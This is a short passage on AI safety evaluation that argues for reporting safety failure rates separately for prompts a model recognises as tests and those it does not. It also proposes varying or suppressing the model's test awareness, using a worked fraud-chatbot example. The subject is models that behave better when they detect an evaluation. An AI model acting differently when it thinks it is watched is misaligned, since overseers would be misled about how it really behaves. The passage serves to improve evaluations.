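Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of test awareness with every safety score. Those two numbers alone can leave readers very uncertain about how often a model fails when it doesn't recognise a test. If the new fraud chatbot scores 8% and recognises 70% of the prompts as tests, its failure rate on the other 30% could be anything from 0% to about 27%. If the developer also published separate failure rates for recognised and unrecognised prompts, readers would see that they were 5% and 15%, and that neither had changed since the old release.

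Even separate rates can mislead, because the prompts a model recognises as tests may also be the most obviously harmful, which it would refuse anyway. Varying whether the model thinks it is being tested, while keeping the prompts the same, is a better check. A developer could run each test normally, with the awareness signal suppressed, and with the purpose of the test stated, and publish all three scores. It would also need to run the unchanged model twice to see how much the scores vary by chance. Outside evaluators could do everything except suppress the signal.
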